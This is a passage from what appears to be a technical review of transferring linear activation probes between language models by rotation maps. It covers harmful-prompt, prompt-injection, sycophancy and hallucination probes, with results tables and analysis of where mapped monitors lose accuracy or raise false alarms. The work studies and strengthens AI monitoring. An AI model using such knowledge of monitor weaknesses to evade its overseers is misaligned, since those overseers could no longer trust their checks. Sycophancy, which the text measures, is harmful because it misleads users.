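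Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

The constraint lets R rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. There is an exact solution. One adds up the products bᵢaᵢᵀ, writes the sum as UDVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and drops the singular values in D:

R = UVᵀ

The mapped probe is w_B = R w_A, where w_A holds the weights of the source probe.

For example, take four sentences with the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the source model and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the target. The sum of the products is a matrix with the rows (0, −2) and (8, 0), and its singular values are 8 and 2. Setting both singular values to 1 gives a matrix with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is a quarter turn. It turns a source probe with weights (1, 2) into a target probe with weights (−2, 1). If a new text has the activation (3, 1) in the source model and (−1, 3)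 in the target, both probes give it a score of 5.

Real models don't match this neatly. Centred activations from 600 sentences also span at most 599 directions, so the mapped probe loses any part of the source probe that lies outside them. Alpman and Altun estimate this loss at 10.5% to 30.4%, depending on the task. Once mapped, the probe is a single vector of weights, so it runs as quickly as any other linear probe.

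### Transfer of labels that describe the text

Alpman and Altun began with two Qwen and two Gemma models, which give 12 ordered pairs of source and target. They later added Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, bringing the total to 30 pairs. The table shows results for probes whose direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The AUROCs come from the first 12 pairs. A native probe is one fitted in the target model itself, and "Kept" is the share of its AUROC above 0.5 that the mapped probe retained. All figures are medians, so the shares can't be calculated exactly from the AUROCs.

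| Label | Native | Mapped | Kept, first 12 pairs | Kept, 18 later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless prompt (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Unsafe or safe prompt (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard or easy maths problem (MATH-500) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The maths label marks how hard a problem is, not whether the model solves it, so even the label that looks closest to decision quality doesn't measure it directly. The truth label doesn't depend on the model either, because the answers come with the dataset. The 86% for TruthfulQA slightly overstates the transfer, because it compares the mapped probe with a native probe of the same simple kind. Against a native logistic regression, which did better than the simple native probe, the mapped probe kept 74%.

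Sadeghi and Becker got a similar result with a different map. They moved truthfulness and sentiment probes between three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's AUROC margin over 0.5.

A native probe fitted on a few labelled examples from the target model can replace the map. Alpman and Altun estimate that the mapped probes did as well as the best native probe fitted on at most 4 labelled examples for XSTest, about 20 for hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 for MATH-500. They recommend fitting a native probe whenever the original labelled texts are still available. Fitting a correctness probe also requires grading the new model's answers, but if the numbers are similar for correctness, grading sixty answers could make the map unnecessary.

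The alarm threshold needs to be checked separately. Alpman and Altun set it to give 5% false alarms on one set of harmless prompts, but the mapped probe then gave 31% on the safe prompts in XSTest. A native probe gave 27%, so most of the problem came from the change of text. When the threshold was set to give 5% false alarms on the safe XSTest prompts, the mapped probe caught 81% of the unsafe ones and the native probe caught 86%.

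### Why better probes and closer maps can transfer worse

The probe that works best in its own model often isn't the one that transfers best. Suppose that the averages of two classes differ by 2 along one direction, where the variance within each class is 4, and by 0.2 along another, where it is 0.01. A difference-of-means probe uses the differences as its weights, 2 and 0.2. A discriminant probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 20. This helps in the source model, where the averages are two standard deviations apart along the second direction and only one along the first. But if the map between the models reproduces the second direction poorly, most of the discriminant probe's weight is applied to noise. Logistic regression makes a similar adjustment for variance as it fits.

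Alpman and Altun found that directions with high variance match better across models than directions with low variance. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of a discriminant probe with almost the full adjustment fell from 0.853 in its own model to 0.602 after mapping, while that of the difference of means fell only from 0.873 to 0.824. With a slightly weaker adjustment, going from 30 to 300 labelled examples raised the probe's AUROC in the source model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered its mapped AUROC from 0.72 to 0.62, because the probe learned more about directions peculiar to the source model. One exception was prompt injections worded differently from the training examples, where mapped logistic probes reached 0.835 and the difference of means 0.781.

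The same problem affects the choice of map, because a map that predicts activations better can transfer probes worse. Alpman and Altun compared the rotation with several more flexible maps, including small neural networks and ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression explained 65% of the variance in held-out activations, while the rotation, with one scale factor added, explained 41%. But the mapped difference-of-means probes averaged 0.870 with ridge regression and 0.891 with the rotation, which also beat every other map they tried.

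The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A probe needs the target's activations translated back into the source model, so the regression runs from target to source. If it predicts the source activation as M h_B, the probe's score is

w_A · (M h_B) = (Mᵀ w_A) · h_B,

and the mapped weights are Mᵀw_A. Sadeghi and Becker use this rule. For a rotation it gives R w_A again. With a ridge penalty of 2, the four sentences give mapped weights of (−1, 0.8) instead of (−2, 1), because the penalty halves the part of the map with little variance but shrinks the other part by only a fifth. Take two texts with the target activations (−1, 3) and (−3, 0). The rotated probe scores them 5 and 6, the same as the source probe would, but the ridge version scores them 3.4 and 3.0 and reverses their order.

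This shrinkage improves the average prediction on noisy activations because low-variance directions contribute little to the error, but a probe may depend on those directions. In the 20,000 sentences, the quarter of directions with the most variance held 97.3% of the total, but 19.6% of the native TruthfulQA probe and 39.6% of the MATH-500 probe lay outside it. Ridge regression shrank the quarter with the least variance about seven times as much as the quarter with the most.

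Carmichael's probe in GPT-2 124M would be especially hard to transfer, since only 3.7% of its direction lies in the ten directions with the most variance. Replacing it with a difference of means might make it easier to transfer, but would also give more weight to the dominant directions, which may mostly reflect confidence. One could check in a single model whether a difference-of-means probe still adds any information about quality beyond confidence before trying any map.

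Two changes improved the rotation without new labels. Fitting it on unlabelled text similar to the test data raised the TruthfulQA result from 0.806 to 0.857 over all 30 pairs, though part of this gain came from using the same question template. Averaging the mapped probes from several source families closed 38% to 46% of the gap to the native probe on every task except hh-rlhf, where there was almost no gap.

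### When the label depends on the target model

Alpman and Altun's test of sycophancy is closer to decision quality. A prompt gets the label 1 if the target model changes its answer to agree with the user's stated view, so the same prompt can have different labels in different models. Over 12 pairs of models, logistic probes scored 0.82 when fitted on the target model itself and 0.62 when mapped from another model. Difference-of-means probes scored 0.78 and 0.71.

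The fall could mean that the map damaged the probe or that the two models behave differently. To separate these causes, Alpman and Altun also scored the source probe in the source model, once against the source model's labels and once against the target model's. The table gives average AUROCs for the difference-of-means probes. The first column of figures covers only prompts where the user's view went against the answer both models would otherwise give.

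| Activations and probe | Labels | User disagrees with both models | All 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, source probe | Source | 0.913 | 0.781 |
| Source model, source probe | Target | 0.800 | 0.758 |
| Target model, mapped probe | Target | 0.798 | 0.707 |
| Target model, native probe | Target | 0.913 | 0.781 |

The top and bottom rows match because every model served equally often as source and target. On the prompts where the user disagreed with both models, switching to the target's labels lowered the score by 0.113, while moving the probe lowered it by only 0.002. The models gave the same label to 70% of these prompts, not much more than chance would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Over all 300 prompts, however, moving the probe accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. These shares are rough because the sample covers only 32 claims and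 four models.

The two middle rows also show that the source probe, reading the source model, predicted the target's behaviour at least as well as the mapped probe reading the target itself. The same was true of logistic probes, by a wider margin. Reading the target's activations therefore gave no benefit here, and a user could have monitored the target just as well by keeping the old model and running it on the same prompts.

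If a map perfectly converted the target model's activations for a text into the source model's activations for the same text, the probe would give the same score as in the source model. It would therefore predict the source model's errors, including those that the target model doesn't make.

Even a probe that is perfect on the source model would lose a lot of accuracy this way. Suppose the source model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, the target gets 300 wrong, and they share 220 of these errors. A probe that flags exactly the source's 400 errors catches 73% of the target's errors but also flags 26% of its right answers. Its AUROC falls from 1 on the source to 0.74 on the target.

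Because real maps are imperfect, a mapped probe might still pick up the target's own uncertainty on texts where the two models differ. This could happen if each model has a direction that tracks its own uncertainty and both are mostly unsure about the same sentences, since the map will then tend to match those directions. The sycophancy results show no sign of this, but correctness may behave differently. In the checkpoint study, the labels also came from each checkpoint's own answers, and the small transformer lost little. However, checkpoints of one model probably fail on many of the same questions, so the two explanations would be hard to tell apart there.

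For decision quality in Carmichael's sense, agreement between the models' labels could be misleading. An odd word in an article gives both models an unexpectedly high loss, so their labels will agree at that position even if neither model's activations predicted it. Fitting a native probe in each model and correlating their scores on the same tokens would be more informative. If the mapped score is related to the loss only through the native score, its partial correlation is roughly the native probe's partial correlation multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. A native partial correlation of 0.25 and a score correlation of 0.6 would give 0.15, which is Carmichael's detection floor.

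Different model families may split the same text into different tokens. One model may treat "Canberra" as a single token while another splits it into "Can" and "berra", and the second piece then has almost no loss. Alpman and Altun avoid this problem by reading only the last token of each prompt.

A linear map can't make a linear probe work in a collapsed model either. The mapped probe is still a linear probe in the target model, so it can't beat the best one available there. In Llama 3.1 8B, Carmichael's refitted probes stayed below 0.12 at every layer, and a probe mapped from Mistral 7B should do no better. But this limit is set by the best possible probe, which refitting doesn't always find. On C4, newly fitted probes mostly failed while frozen ones kept some signal, so a mapped probe could in principle beat one fitted badly in the target model.

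### Mapped probes for a model's own mistakes

The closest test of a mapped error probe uses models that answer questions about images. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from six such models and marked the words that the image contradicted or didn't support. They fitted a probe on LLaVA 1.5 7B and applied it unchanged to the other five. The probe is a small, nonlinear neural network that reads the whole answer in both directions.

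Shi and colleagues fitted the map by running unlabelled answers from each target model through LLaVA as well, then matching the two models' activations word by word with ridge regression. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which combine the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that are flagged. "Native" is a probe of the same type trained on labels from the target model itself. Qwen3.5 4B has no native probe because Shi and colleagues held back its labels. The last column uses each written word's token loss as the warning signal.

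| Model | Native | Mapped from LLaVA | Token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 55.2 | 53.0 | 27.9 |
| InternVL2 4B | 58.0 | 55.6 | 26.4 |
| GLM-4.6V Flash | 54.1 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 53.1 | 47.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | – | 47.8 | 22.8 |

The mapped probe was nearly as good as the native one in two models and clearly worse in GLM-4.6V Flash and InternVL3.5. Part of that gap may come from the alarm threshold, which Shi and colleagues also reused from LLaVA. In all five models, the mapped probe did far better than token loss, so it measured more than how unlikely each word was.

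The target models made these mistakes themselves, but the labels still describe the input in a sense. Once an answer says that a red car is blue, the word "blue" is wrong whichever model reads it. LLaVA or any other capable model could in principle detect the error from the same image and answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which saw the image and the answer but no activations, scored 63.9 to 78.3 and beat every probe in all six models. *HalluWord* therefore fits the pattern that probes transfer well when the labels are about the text. It doesn't show that a mapped probe can predict an error before the model makes it.

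For errors already in the text, a user can also avoid the map. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses one observer model, with its own probe, to read text from any other model, so the probe's activation space stays the same when the writing model changes. Changing the task can still hurt performance. Probes fitted on one hallucination dataset, RAGTruth, scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in another, HaluEval, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. An observer also has no access to the writing model's own uncertainty, which is what a quality probe is supposed to read.

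A direct test would label questions by each model's own answers and score the mapped probe on the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. On these, a probe that reads the source model's errors would score below 0.5 for the target, and one that reads the target's own state would score above 0.5. Sadeghi and Becker's work on PopQA is a suitable starting point, since they label questions this way and measure how far the models agree on which ones they can get right. For token loss, the same comparison would need no grading and could use two readable Pythia models that share a tokeniser, such as the 2.8B and 6.9B.
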